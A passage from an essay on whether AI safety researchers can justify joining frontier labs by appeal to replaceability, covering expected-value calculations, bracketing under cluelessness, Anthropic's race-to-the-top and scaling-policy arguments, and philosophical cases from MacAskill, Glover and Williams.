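Nobody knows *rH* precisely, and using its most likely value can give the wrong answer. Suppose there is an 80% chance that others would have produced 95% of a spillover and a 20% chance that they would have produced none of it. The most likely value of *rH* is 0.95, but the average is 0.76. With *H* = 4, the remaining harm is 0.2 using the most likely value and 0.96 using the average. If *B* = 3 and *rB* = 0.8, the remaining safety benefit is 0.6. The job's net value is therefore 0.4 using the most likely value of *rH*, but its expected value is −0.36.

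When somebody's best guess is that 95% of the acceleration would have happened anyway, the true figure can be far lower but not much higher, unless the replacement would have done more harm. The average of the possible figures is therefore usually below the best guess. The same is true of *rB*, because a safety researcher whom others would probably have replaced may still have a small chance of doing something nobody else would have done, which raises the expected benefit.

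Multiplying the average harm by the average share that wouldn't have happened anyway can also understate the net harm, because the largest spillovers may be the hardest to replace. Suppose nine projects in ten do 1 unit of harm each, 95% of which would have happened anyway. The tenth does 30 units, half of which would have happened anyway. The average harm is 3.9 and the average *rH* is 0.905, so multiplying the averages gives a net harm of about 0.37 per project. The true average net harm is about 1.5, roughly four times as much, and nearly all of it comes from the tenth project. A researcher who can't tell in advance which kind of project they have should use the higher figure.

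80,000 Hours concluded that anyone who relies on replaceability should either research their own situation in detail or give more weight to things that are easier to judge, such as how well the job suits them and what skills they would gain. This advice is reasonable for choosing between two ordinary jobs, but it helps less when the possible harm is a large part of the decision, because being good at a job tends to increase its harms as well as its benefits.

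### Small, offset or unpredictable

People leave an effect out of a calculation because they know it is small, think something else offsets it, or can't tell whether it is good or bad. Replaceability supports only the claim that the effect is small. Christiano's defence of RLHF used all three, and they are easy to confuse.

Besides claiming that safety researchers contribute only a small part of total progress, he argued that without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer. Progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. Companies would also have started their later growth from a lower level of spending, and he thought the world would be safer if the first AI able to transform society cost $10 billion to train instead of $1 billion. He expected most useful safety work to happen once researchers had systems close to the dangerous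 ones, so extra time at the beginning was worth less. Overall, he thought these effects cancelled most of the benefit of slowing down.

The argument that acceleration now prevents a more abrupt change later would apply even if nobody else could have developed RLHF. If acceleration does 4 units of harm but prevents 3.5, the net harm, *H*, is only 0.5. Anyone who also appeals to replaceability has to discount the prevented harm by the same proportion. If 90% of the acceleration would have happened anyway, so would 90% of the smoother progress, and *H* falls to 0.05. Discounting only the 4 units of harm would make speeding up AI look like a net benefit of 3.1 units.

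Christiano also called an earlier awakening "plausibly positive", which leaves doubt about whether the effect is good or harmful. Replaceability can't resolve that doubt. Suppose a researcher's effect on competition between labs could be anywhere from 10 units of good to 10 units of harm, and 90% of it would have happened anyway. The range then shrinks to between 1 unit of good and 1 unit of harm, which is too small to change the decision if the safety benefit is 2 units but could still change it if the benefit is 0.6.

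An effect should sometimes be included even when its sign is uncertain. If it is equally likely to be 10 units of good or 10 units of harm, its expected value is zero. If harm has a 60% chance, the expected value is −2, and the researcher should include it. The decision is harder when the evidence doesn't justify any particular probability, which philosophers call cluelessness. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer Impartial Partially, distinguishes cluelessness, where nobody knows whether the expected difference is above or below zero, from exact cancellation, where it is known to be zero.

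### Setting aside what nobody can predict

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to decide in such cases. Its example is a choice between two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation can save a child, which counts as 10 units of good, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation can grant a sick child's wish, which counts as 1. Future generations lose 100 units if the world runs out of resources and gain 50 if it doesn't. The chance of running out is 30% if Make-A-Wish gets the money. If the Against Malaria Foundation gets it, the chance could be anywhere from 30% to 80%, because the long-term effects of saving lives are hard to predict.

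The wish donation is worth 6 units overall. The malaria donation is worth between −60 and 15, and is better than the wish donation only if the chance of running out is below 36%. Kollin and colleagues call one option better only if it does at least as well at every probability in the range and better at one or more. By that standard, neither donation is better. Bracketing sets aside the people for whom the comparison is unclear (here, future generations) and compares the effects on everyone else. For them, the malaria donation is worth 10 units and the wish donation is worth 1, so the malaria donation is better.

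Bracketing sets aside people rather than individual effects, and largely the same people stand to gain from the safety work and lose from the acceleration. If the overall effect on them is unclear, *B* and *H* both disappear from the calculation, so a safety researcher cannot use bracketing to set aside the acceleration and keep the safety benefit. The decision would then depend on side effects, such as fewer software faults for the lab's customers or the good done by the researcher's donations.

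Impartial Partially quotes a related problem that Anthony DiGiovanni, one of its authors, had raised earlier. People can divide up an action's effects in many ways, and different divisions favour different choices. One person can count only the lives a malaria donation saves, while another counts only a possible happy future that the donation makes slightly less likely. Similarly, a lab's supporter could count the safety benefit and set aside the acceleration, while a critic did the reverse. Fixing the set of people in advance and considering every effect on each of them prevents this.

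Kollin and colleagues think cluelessness extends to much of the work on reducing catastrophic risks, because it can backfire. For example, research meant to prevent pandemics might help someone make a biological weapon. They conclude that bracketing favours helping people in the near future. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill had been more optimistic when they considered imprecise probabilities. They did not think any reasonable range would include a probability on which AI safety spending saved as few as 0.001 lives per $100. Kollin and colleagues call this confidence unjustified. But if dangerous AI could arrive within a few years, many of the people at risk are already alive, so a focus on the near future does not by itself rule out AI safety work. The researcher would still need to know whether a particular job makes those people safer.

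Bracketing can set people aside in two ways. Bottom-up bracketing considers each person separately and ignores anyone for whom the comparison is unclear. Top-down bracketing looks for the largest groups whose total gain or loss is clear. Suppose the first option gives Ann 1 unit and gives either Ben or Cara 10, while the second gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever of Ben and Cara would get nothing under the first. Nobody knows which of them that is. Ann is the only individual who clearly does better under one option, so bottom-up bracketing chooses the first, although the second is certain to produce 20 units instead of 11. Kollin and colleagues prefer top-down bracketing for this reason. *Impartial Partially* defends the bottom-up version because only Ann has a definite complaint about either choice.

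The main objection to both versions is that they can rank options in a circle. In this example from Kollin and colleagues, nobody has any idea how likely the event is:

| Option | First person | Second person if the event happens | Second person if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Y | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | 10 | 20 |

It is unclear whether X or Y is better for the second person, so under bracketing only the first person counts, and X ranks above Y. Y ranks above Z for the same reason. But Z is better than X for the second person whatever happens, by more than the first person loses, so Z ranks above X. Someone who ranks options in a circle like this can end up giving away value for nothing. For example, a person who has X might swap it for a slightly worse version of X because they foresee that later offers would otherwise leave them with Y, which they like even less.

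Kollin and colleagues reply that people should choose between whole plans. They should first reject any plan that includes a choice that is clearly worse for everyone taken together, then use bracketing only to compare the plans that remain. This rules out the worse version of X, because Z was available and clearly better. Kollin and colleagues aren't confident that this is the best rule, partly because it may undervalue information that would change whom to set aside. That is a serious limitation for career decisions, since people learn a lot about a lab only after they join.

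The debate was still open in August 2026, when Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, announced the winners of an essay competition on cluelessness. It drew 76 entries, but the three judges, who included DiGiovanni and his co-author Jesse Clifton, had not significantly changed their minds. The winner, Elliott Thornley, argued that even a range of probabilities lets people rule out some options. Suppose staying at a lab is worth 10 units on one probability and −10 on another, and campaigning for a pause is worth the reverse. A third job worth −1 on both can be ruled out, because tossing a coin between the first two is worth 0 on either. Clifton liked the argument but thought it gave little support to the options that remain. Working for a relatively responsible AI lab might be the best choice on one probability and terrible on another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause.

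DiGiovanni doubted that the most defensible forms of bracketing would give practical guidance. Even a malaria donation seems to help some people in the far future and harm others, with no clear way to weigh the two groups. A change in when powerful AI arrives would probably also help some and harm others, so bracketing may give a safety researcher no answer about whether to take the job.

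## Whether another company would have built it

A safety researcher at Anthropic could accept that their work speeds up Anthropic but deny that it speeds up AI overall, because OpenAI or Google would have built equally powerful systems anyway. AI companies use much the same argument to defend their own existence. They say that if powerful AI is coming whatever any one company does, a careful developer that joins the leaders adds little danger and may make the others safer.

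### Anthropic's version of the argument

Dario Amodei and colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei writes that they hoped to make AI less dangerous than it would be "if we didn't exist", by making the whole industry safer as well as their own models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes this as a middle way between building AI too fast, which would be reckless, and not building it, which would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments.

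Amodei calls Anthropic's influence on other companies the "race to the top". For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in those practices.

Until February 2026, Anthropic also promised to reduce the risks from its own models to an acceptable level whether or not its competitors did the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, no longer includes that promise. The company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it won't promise to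 do alone. The old promise was conditional too, because Anthropic had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones, as *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes.

Anthropic calls the replaceability argument marginal risk analysis, which means arguing that its own systems add relatively little risk, given the "risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on this argument to go ahead, it has to explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and how that affected its decision. It also has to describe the benefits of continuing and its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument is a major factor in the decision, Anthropic needs approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint most of the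 board.

None of these rules requires Anthropic to estimate how much it speeds up its competitors. The word "unavoidably" is accurate only if their systems would become just as dangerous, just as soon, if Anthropic didn't exist.

Anthropic's promises to delay also depend on its competitors. They apply to models that could replace its researchers or dramatically accelerate AI progress:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it loses its lead.
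- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither promise covers a close race with a careless competitor, which is where the replaceability argument is most tempting. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in situations they don't cover, but it hasn't committed to pausing. Close races are also common, since by Amodei's account US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

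It is unclear whether Anthropic has reached the point where these promises apply. When it said in November that it had met its threshold, it was referring to expected future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already called it plausible that Anthropic's July models crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Even if Anthropic has such a model, the first promise applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor is close.

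### When a company speeds up its rivals

The company-level argument holds only if rivals would have reached the same point at about the same time, the company hasn't sped them up, and it is more careful than they are. The second condition is especially hard to check because rivals set their pace partly in response to competitors.

Suppose a new company makes its rivals progress 10% faster for five years and ends up level with them. The rivals have made five and a half years' worth of progress in five years, so without the company they would have needed another six months. The company would still look completely replaceable, because closing it at that point would leave the most advanced AI just as advanced. If a company makes its rivals faster by a proportion *g* over a period *T*, it brings AI forward by *g* × *T*, plus whatever lead it has over them.

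The company might still do good overall. If its example reduces the chance of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point, and each month of acceleration raises it by 0.1 points, six months of acceleration still leave the chance 0.4 points lower. With these numbers, the company does net harm if it accelerates its rivals by more than ten months, which means making them more than about 17% faster over the five years.

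The race to the top works because other companies respond to Anthropic. A company that copies Anthropic's safety practices to attract recruits will presumably also try to match its products to attract customers. Amodei admits that although Anthropic has more influence when it leads, "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. The safety gains don't justify the added speed if even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low, as Mowshowitz believes. Amodei also says that a company can lead a race to the top from behind, though less powerfully, which weakens the case for being first.

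Anthropic could still improve its rivals' safety without speeding them up if they were already going as fast as they could. A lab that is already buying every chip it can get can't respond to a new competitor by buying more. If Anthropic closed, other labs would probably take most of its chips, much as OpenAI's other models took up most of the computing power that Astra lost in August. But this argument is a better defence of Anthropic today than of its early years, when large technology companies could have spent much more on language models and chose not to.

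### How rivals reacted to ChatGPT

Google invented the transformer, the type of neural network that OpenAI used for GPT, and had its own chatbot, LaMDA, before ChatGPT came out. The journalist Karen Hao reports that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, responded to GPT-3 in 2020 by urging his staff to pool their computing power and train one giant model. Google's leaders didn't take up the idea until ChatGPT alarmed them. They then merged the company's two main AI labs to build Gemini. Hao reports that Meta's leaders and Chinese investors also held back, and concludes that before ChatGPT, nobody besides OpenAI was spending heavily on larger models without reservation.

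If Hao is right, OpenAI's rivals were able to build something like ChatGPT but not yet willing to pay for it. Google's quick response is therefore evidence for both sides. It suggests that Google already had most of what it needed, but also that it might have waited much longer if a competitor hadn't succeeded first.

Christiano's lower estimate, that releasing ChatGPT brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, assumes that OpenAI would still have released GPT-4 and that GPT-4 would have impressed the public anyway. These assumptions are reasonable for judging the effect of ChatGPT alone, but not for judging the effect of OpenAI as a whole, because GPT-4 would not have existed without OpenAI.

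One critic guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, but it may have brought powerful AI forward by much less. Suppose the product came three years early and the excitement about it made progress 10% faster. Over those three years, the industry would gain about 16 weeks' worth of progress at the old pace. Without the early product, the industry would have to make that progress later, at the faster pace, which would delay powerful AI by about 14 weeks. To defend a much larger figure, the critic would have to show that the excitement sped up progress much more, or that progress would have stalled without it.

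### Anthropic's founders

The same critic charges that Anthropic's leading researchers were moderate accelerationists, who sped up AI while giving safety as their reason. At OpenAI, Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. Hao reports that he wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer, at a time when a few dozen chips counted as a lot. Some colleagues argued for a more gradual approach. Amodei thought OpenAI should build larger models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, to give it a longer lead.

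OpenAI nevertheless opened GPT-3 to outside developers in 2020. Amodei and several future colleagues at Anthropic also published their research on scaling laws, which describe how models improve as their size, data and computing power increase. The critic argues that this showed competitors how to catch up, which is hard to reconcile with wanting a lead to allow time for safety.

An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied that many of the critic's factual claims were wrong and that Hao was not a reliable source on the company, but didn't have time to go through the details. Another commenter thought critics overvalue small delays, and argued that when people who worry about AI refuse to build it, the main effect is that less worried people build it instead, with any delay a side effect. The critic also acknowledges that OpenAI leaders outside Amodei's group wanted to build larger models.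 The company might therefore have built GPT-3 without Amodei, though perhaps later or on a smaller scale.

Founding Anthropic did not at first add many researchers to the field, since the founders already worked on AI. Their departure may have slowed OpenAI for a while, but the new company was also another competitor, with its own investors, chips and recruits. One early investor says that the founders would have had no trouble raising money elsewhere, and that in most alternative histories venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start. That is a good argument that the investor was replaceable, but it doesn't show that a similar company would have existed without Anthropic.

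By September 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) was describing Anthropic as the company winning the race. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with Anthropic, some of them arguing that it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. In November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. These judgements come from people who know the industry well, but nobody seems to have estimated how much Anthropic's existence has sped up OpenAI and Google.

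### Whether Anthropic is more careful

80,000 Hours thinks that Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which both adopted similar policies within about a year. This is some of the best evidence for a race to the top. But competitors can also copy a weaker policy. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, worried in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that other companies would use Anthropic's 2026 changes as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, GovAI still preferred that Anthropic be honest about what it would do rather than make promises it wouldn't keep.

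Anthropic sometimes slows down without waiting for others. It postponed training its next model by at least six weeks while moving more than 100 employees from building models to work such as alignment and security, on top of dozens it had already moved. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors didn't seem to think that slowing down alone necessarily does a company great harm.

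Amodei has also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try this without waiting for other companies, but for only 14 days per model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. If it takes six more generations of models to reach a critical level of capability, as Häggström optimistically assumes, the waits add up to 12 weeks. The delay would probably be shorter, because Anthropic could keep using its older models for research during the waits.

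Rivals may respond when a company slows down as well as when it speeds up. Karpf notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both reacted favourably to Amodei's call for a slower pace. Agreeing with an essay commits them to little, but it is at least a reason not to assume that they would continue at full speed whatever Anthropic did.

Governments face a similar question. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China still seemed determined to compete, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI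 first. Both accept that stopping alone could be unwise if a rival is determined to continue, but they disagree about whether to find out how determined China is before continuing.

### Whether slowing down now means faster progress later

Some people defend early acceleration even if rivals would not have caused it. They worry that without it, progress would be more abrupt later. 80,000 Hours calls this a hardware overhang when growing computing power is the cause.

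Suppose the computing power available for training doubles every year, and developers normally use all of it. After one year they train a model with twice today's computing power, and after two years one with four times as much. If they instead stop for two years while computing power keeps growing, they can then go straight to the second model. It arrives on the same date as it would have without the pause, but nobody has had a year to study the first one.

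Remmelt Ellen objected that computing power might not keep growing during a pause, because AI companies buy so many of the chips. If growth stopped completely for the two years, developers would still train the smaller model first, and the larger one would arrive two years later than it would have without the pause. If computing power doubled only once in that time, developers would still start with the smaller model and train the larger one a year later. The pause would then delay the larger model by a year without causing an unusual jump. But if researchers kept experimenting during the pause, better training methods could accumulate and make a jump more likely.

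The overhang argument favours going faster while AI is fairly harmless and slower once it becomes dangerous. Amodei similarly thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He believes an extra year or two now, spent studying today's models, could greatly reduce the risk.

Acceleration in the early years may make it harder to slow down later. If ChatGPT drew Google, Meta and Chinese investors further into the race, it used up some of the overhang but also strengthened the competitors that Anthropic now gives as a reason not to stop alone. A company that helped start the race and counts the smoother progress as a benefit should also accept some responsibility for the competition.

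Critics also object that the overhang argument assumes powerful AI is inevitable. They say governments can ban new technologies, especially before they become profitable and society comes to depend on them. One commenter replied that there is little evidence anyone could have prevented advances in AI, given today's economy and international politics. If the critics are right, early acceleration was especially harmful, because it used up the years when a ban would have been easiest.

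### A replaceable researcher at an irreplaceable company

Suppose a company with 1,000 researchers brings AI forward by 180 days, and each researcher contributes equally, or a little over four hours. If 95% of that contribution would have happened anyway because the company would have hired someone else, each researcher accelerates AI by about 13 minutes, and all 1,000 together by nine days. The other 171 days are left out of the total because each calculation assumes that the company would still exist to hire a replacement. That assumption doesn't hold for the company's founders, or for a group of researchers large enough to close the company by leaving.

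Conversely, a researcher can be almost irreplaceable to a lab but make little difference to when the field advances. If only one person can make a lab's new training method work, the lab might fall six months behind without them. But if a rival reaches the same point a week after that lab would have, the field loses only a week. This assumes that competition from the lab wasn't what made the rival so fast.

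Multiplying the two discounts can understate what a researcher who is replaceable in both ways adds, because the lab's next candidate would still have to work somewhere. Suppose that candidate would do 95% as much work as the researcher, and rivals would make up for 95% of any work the lab didn't do. Multiplying the discounts gives 5% of 5%, or 0.25% of what the researcher produces. But if a rival creates a job for the next candidate, the field gains as much work as the researcher produces, with 5% at the first lab and 95% at the rival. Even if 95% of that work would have happened anyway, the remaining 5% is 20 times the 0.25% estimate.

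## Doing harm that another person would have done

Suppose that if a researcher turns down a job at a frontier lab, the next candidate takes it, does the same work and brings AI forward by the same few minutes. Taking the job then has no counterfactual impact on the pace of AI. But many philosophers think an act can be wrong even if people would have suffered just as much without it.

### Shooting someone before a hitman does

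A hitman is about to shoot a man, and nobody can stop it. A second before the hitman fires, a bystander shoots the man dead. This is a case of pre-emption, in which one agent causes an outcome that another was ready to cause. If harming someone means leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been, the bystander harmed the victim only by shortening his life by a second, even though the bystander killed him.

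80,000 Hours used this example in 2015 to explain why people shouldn't ignore the harm a job does. It noted that the shooting is wrong according to most non-consequentialist theories, which hold that an act can be wrong for reasons other than its results. A common explanation is that the victim has a right not to be killed, which he holds against each person separately, so the hitman's plan to violate it doesn't release anyone else from the duty to respect it. Otherwise, if two hitmen were both about to fire, whichever one fired could excuse himself by truthfully saying that the man would have died anyway, and researchers at rival AI labs could use the same excuse.

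Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, need another reason to call the shooting wrong. 80,000 Hours suggested that doing harm could damage a person's character and reputation, or encourage others to do the same. These effects are real but could be small. Utilitarianism, the best-known consequentialist theory, tells people to bring about the most well-being overall. Philosophers today widely reject it, as Venkatesh acknowledges in *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons*, a thesis written in its defence. An argument from replaceability that worked only for utilitarians would therefore persuade few philosophers.

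### MacAskill's argument about victims

MacAskill tried to give an argument that non-consequentialists could accept too. In one of his examples, Sophie could earn more as an engineer at a petrochemical company than in any other job, and she would donate much of her pay. The company adds to carbon dioxide emissions and so speeds up climate change. His case for taking the job runs roughly as follows:

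1. Many people want the job, so if Sophie declines, another engineer will take it.
2. Sophie would cause no more emissions than that engineer, and might cause fewer because she cares about the damage.
3. So nobody is worse off than if she had declined.
4. Some people are better off, because of her donations.
5. So the people worst affected by climate change would want her to take the job, if they understood the facts and considered their own interests.
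6. The objection to the job was that it harms these people. If they would all want her to take it, the objection fails.

MacAskill concludes that the job is ethically preferable to a harmless one that pays much less. He ranks careers by the altruistic reasons for choosing them, and says the paper isn't about what anyone is obliged to do.

Step 3 works because carbon dioxide harms everyone slightly, whoever emits it. MacAskill contrasts this with a surgeon who kills a healthy patient and uses the organs to save five others. That patient would otherwise have lived, so the patient has a complaint against the surgeon that nobody has against Sophie.

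Step 6 is easier to doubt. Suppose someone pays the bystander to shoot first, and the bystander gives the money to the victim's children. The victim loses only a second of life, and he might well have preferred this to being shot by the hitman. Many people would still think the shooting was wrong unless he had actually agreed to it, even if he would have agreed had someone explained the situation.

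If faster AI progress raises the chance that AI kills everyone, the potential victims are the people alive at the time, whichever researcher contributed to the progress. A safety researcher is like Sophie in this respect. But Sophie's donations help only some of the people her company harms, while good safety research protects the same people whom the spillover endangers. Suppose the research lowers each person's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by three in a billion and the spillover raises it by one in a billion. Each person's chance of dying then falls by two in a billion, so an informed person who cared about survival would want the researcher to take the job, even if nobody else would have produced the spillover. If the two figures were reversed, the researcher would need to appeal to replaceability to answer the objection.

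Other harms don't fall on everyone equally. One AI model might help a criminal defraud a particular pensioner, and a different model might help defraud someone else. Some people would also gain if advanced AI arrived earlier. Someone with a fatal illness that it might cure could reasonably want it a week sooner, while a healthy 20-year-old might prefer to wait until it was safer. No lab has asked these people what they want, and there may be no choice that all of them would want.

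### Harm that someone foresees but does not intend

MacAskill accepts that his first argument fails when taking a job changes who gets hurt. He imagines a trader who donates her earnings, some of which come from speculating on wheat. He assumes that this speculation makes prices less stable and damages poor people's livelihoods. Her replacement would have made different trades and hurt different people. A family that loses its income because of her trades would have kept it if she had turned down the job, even if the total harm would have been the same.

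He therefore relies on the distinction between intending a harm and merely foreseeing it. The surgeon's plan needs the patient to die. The trader's plan would work just as well if nobody suffered, and she would change jobs if a harmless one paid as much. MacAskill considers two versions of her case:

- If she does less harm than her replacement would, she is like someone who diverts a runaway train from a track with five people on it to a track with one. He thinks this can justify taking the job even if she earns no more than she would elsewhere.
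- If she does as much harm or more, she is like a pilot who bombs an ammunition factory to shorten a war, knowing that some civilians will die. The good has to be much greater than the harm. It would not be right, he says, to kill 100 civilians in order to save 101 others.

Safety researchers rarely intend the harm their spillover might do. The OpenAI team that built a code reviewer wanted it to be useful, since a reviewer that nobody uses catches no bugs. But wanting a useful tool is different from wanting dangerous AI to arrive sooner, and the tool's safety benefit doesn't depend on that. The case is less clear when a lab deliberately builds the most capable models to gain influence over its rivals. Acceleration is then close to being part of the plan, though the lab still doesn't intend the danger.

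This distinction does little to separate safety researchers from their colleagues. Hardly anyone who works on capabilities intends a catastrophe either, so if good intentions were enough, they would excuse almost everyone at the lab. The requirement that the good be much greater than the harm matters more. In the earlier example, a researcher's safety work is expected to save 100 lives and its spillover to cause 80 deaths. A consequentialist would count that as a gain of 20 lives. Someone who accepts MacAskill's remark about the 100 civilians would probably reject the work, because the benefit is only a quarter larger than the harm.

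### Doing the job less harmfully

Oskar Schindler ran factories that made mess kits, and later ammunition, for the Nazis. He used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews, and deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. MacAskill points out that almost everyone admires this decision, and thinks they would still admire it if Schindler could have escaped and saved far fewer people. Anyone who thinks it is always wrong to work for an immoral organisation has to explain why Schindler was right.

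The example does refute that general rule, but few jobs resemble his. Schindler knew whom he was saving and what would happen to them without him. A safety researcher's choice is closer to one in 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* (2017), which asks whether someone should work at a lab developing dangerous biotechnology so that they can blow the whistle on anything especially dangerous. Like Schindler, the whistleblower has to be inside the organisation to do good, while Sophie could donate from any well-paid job. But the whistleblower may wait for years without seeing anything to report, and will have helped with the research in the meantime.

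In his second step, MacAskill also compares only the two people who might fill the job. Since the displaced candidate may do capabilities work elsewhere, a researcher who is only slightly more careful than their replacement may still add to the total amount of such work.

Schindler's inefficiency was also a deception. In his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, Jonathan Glover considered a similar plan, in which a scientist takes a job developing chemical weapons and works as slowly as possible without getting fired. Glover warned that constant deception is hard to confine to one part of life. The scientist may also feel a self-disgust that no argument can remove, and people generally need some self-respect to go on acting morally. Safety researchers can often avoid this by openly choosing projects with little spillover. Deliberately doing product work badly is riskier,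 especially in a job where colleagues have to trust the researcher's warnings about danger.

### Which jobs the argument would exclude

MacAskill distinguished "morally controversial" work, such as petrochemicals, the arms industry and some kinds of finance, from "reprehensible" careers, such as hit man, concentration camp guard, drug dealer and child trafficker, which he did not want to defend. *If you want to do the most good* (2015), a blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, objected that replaceability alone can't separate the two groups. Someone else equally qualified might be willing to deal drugs or drop a nuclear bomb, and an altruist could always claim that they would do less harm than that person.

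MacAskill gave two practical reasons for excluding reprehensible careers: a morally sensitive person could hardly bring themselves to do such work, and it would give philanthropy a bad name. The post answered that people who commit terrible crimes often think of themselves as good. The Colombian drug lord Pablo Escobar, for example, built houses, schools and health centres. Reputation doesn't separate reprehensible careers from other careers either, since many people despise bankers and drug dealers are popular in some places.

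The post set aside MacAskill's non-consequentialist reasons, which are more promising. A hit man intends to kill, so he can't call the death a side effect. But MacAskill presents his argument about victims as a separate defence that doesn't depend on intention. If another killer would take the contract anyway, and the hit man donates his fee, that argument seems to excuse him too.

In the comments, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell suggested a clearer boundary. Reprehensible careers involve acts that are wrong in themselves, such as gross violations of people's rights. Replaceability could matter for other jobs, whose harms are indirect and may be better blamed on the system as a whole. The post's author thought this would work in most cases but leave grey areas, such as legal speculation on food, which might indirectly violate a right to adequate food.

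AI research may be another grey area. An engineer who improves a code reviewer attacks nobody, and any catastrophe would depend on many later decisions by other people. But exposing people to a risk of death without their consent can also violate their rights if the risk is large enough. In the earlier example, 14 minutes of acceleration raised everyone's chance of dying by one in 100 million. Drivers impose small risks on strangers all the time, and hardly anyone thinks this violates the strangers' rights. The researcher's case is harder because the same small risk falls on 8 billion people.

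Cholbi (2020), in *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*, sets a stricter limit. Cholbi considers jobs wrong in themselves if they involve killing or severely injuring people, cheating them, violating their rights or causing them significant harm, and makes no exception for jobs that someone else would otherwise have done. In Cholbi's view, biological research is a perfectly good career, but developing ever more lethal germs for warfare is not. By the same reasoning, one job at an AI lab could be acceptable and another unacceptable.

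Cholbi uses replaceability to limit how much good people have to do. In one example, Gina, a biochemist, can either do laboratory research she would enjoy or lobby for the approval of a drug that would help hundreds of premature babies a year. She may choose the research, partly because several classmates could do the lobbying. On this view, someone with the skills for AI safety research may decline it because others could do it, but can't use the same excuse for taking a job that is wrong in itself.

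### George and Jim

The best-known examples of harm that someone else would do anyway come from the philosopher Bernard Williams's argument against utilitarianism in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973).

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and the strain of supporting the family on his wife's earnings is hurting them all. An older colleague can get him a decently paid job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such research, though his wife sees nothing particularly wrong with it. The colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on even if George refuses, and that the job would then go to a chemist who has no scruples and would probably pursue the work with more enthusiasm.

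Jim, a botanist on an expedition, arrives in a small South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The government chose the captives at random and wants their deaths to discourage protests. The captain offers Jim, as an honoured guest, the privilege of shooting one of them. If he accepts, the other nineteen will go free, but if he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. The captives understand the offer and are begging Jim to accept.

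Williams thought that George would be right to refuse but that Jim should probably shoot, though people sometimes remember him as saying that both men should refuse. He objected that utilitarianism makes the answer obvious in both cases, and reaches its answers without considering who would be doing the harm. MacAskill uses the verdict on Jim to support his petrochemical example, because Jim's shooting would also leave nobody worse off and some people better off.

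But Sophie's case is weaker than Jim's in two ways. Jim's captives are asking him to shoot, while MacAskill relies on what the victims of climate change would want if they knew enough. Jim also knows almost exactly what will happen if he refuses. The public hasn't asked a safety researcher to join a lab, and nobody can say with much confidence what the lab and its rivals would do without that researcher.

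### What integrity adds

Utilitarianism holds people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. Williams calls this negative responsibility. On this view, if George refuses the job, he is responsible for any extra weapons that the more enthusiastic chemist develops in his place. George's duty then depends on a stranger's character. He has to take the job because the other chemist is keen, but he could refuse it if that chemist were lazy.

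Williams objects that this ignores George's relation to his own actions. George may have built his life around opposing these weapons. A utilitarian can count the distress he would feel at giving up that commitment, but other people's interests will usually outweigh that distress. Williams thinks this misses the point. George opposes the research because he thinks it is wrong, not because it would upset him. If he has to abandon his convictions whenever other people's plans change the calculation, his actions no longer come from what he believes, which Williams calls an attack on his integrity.

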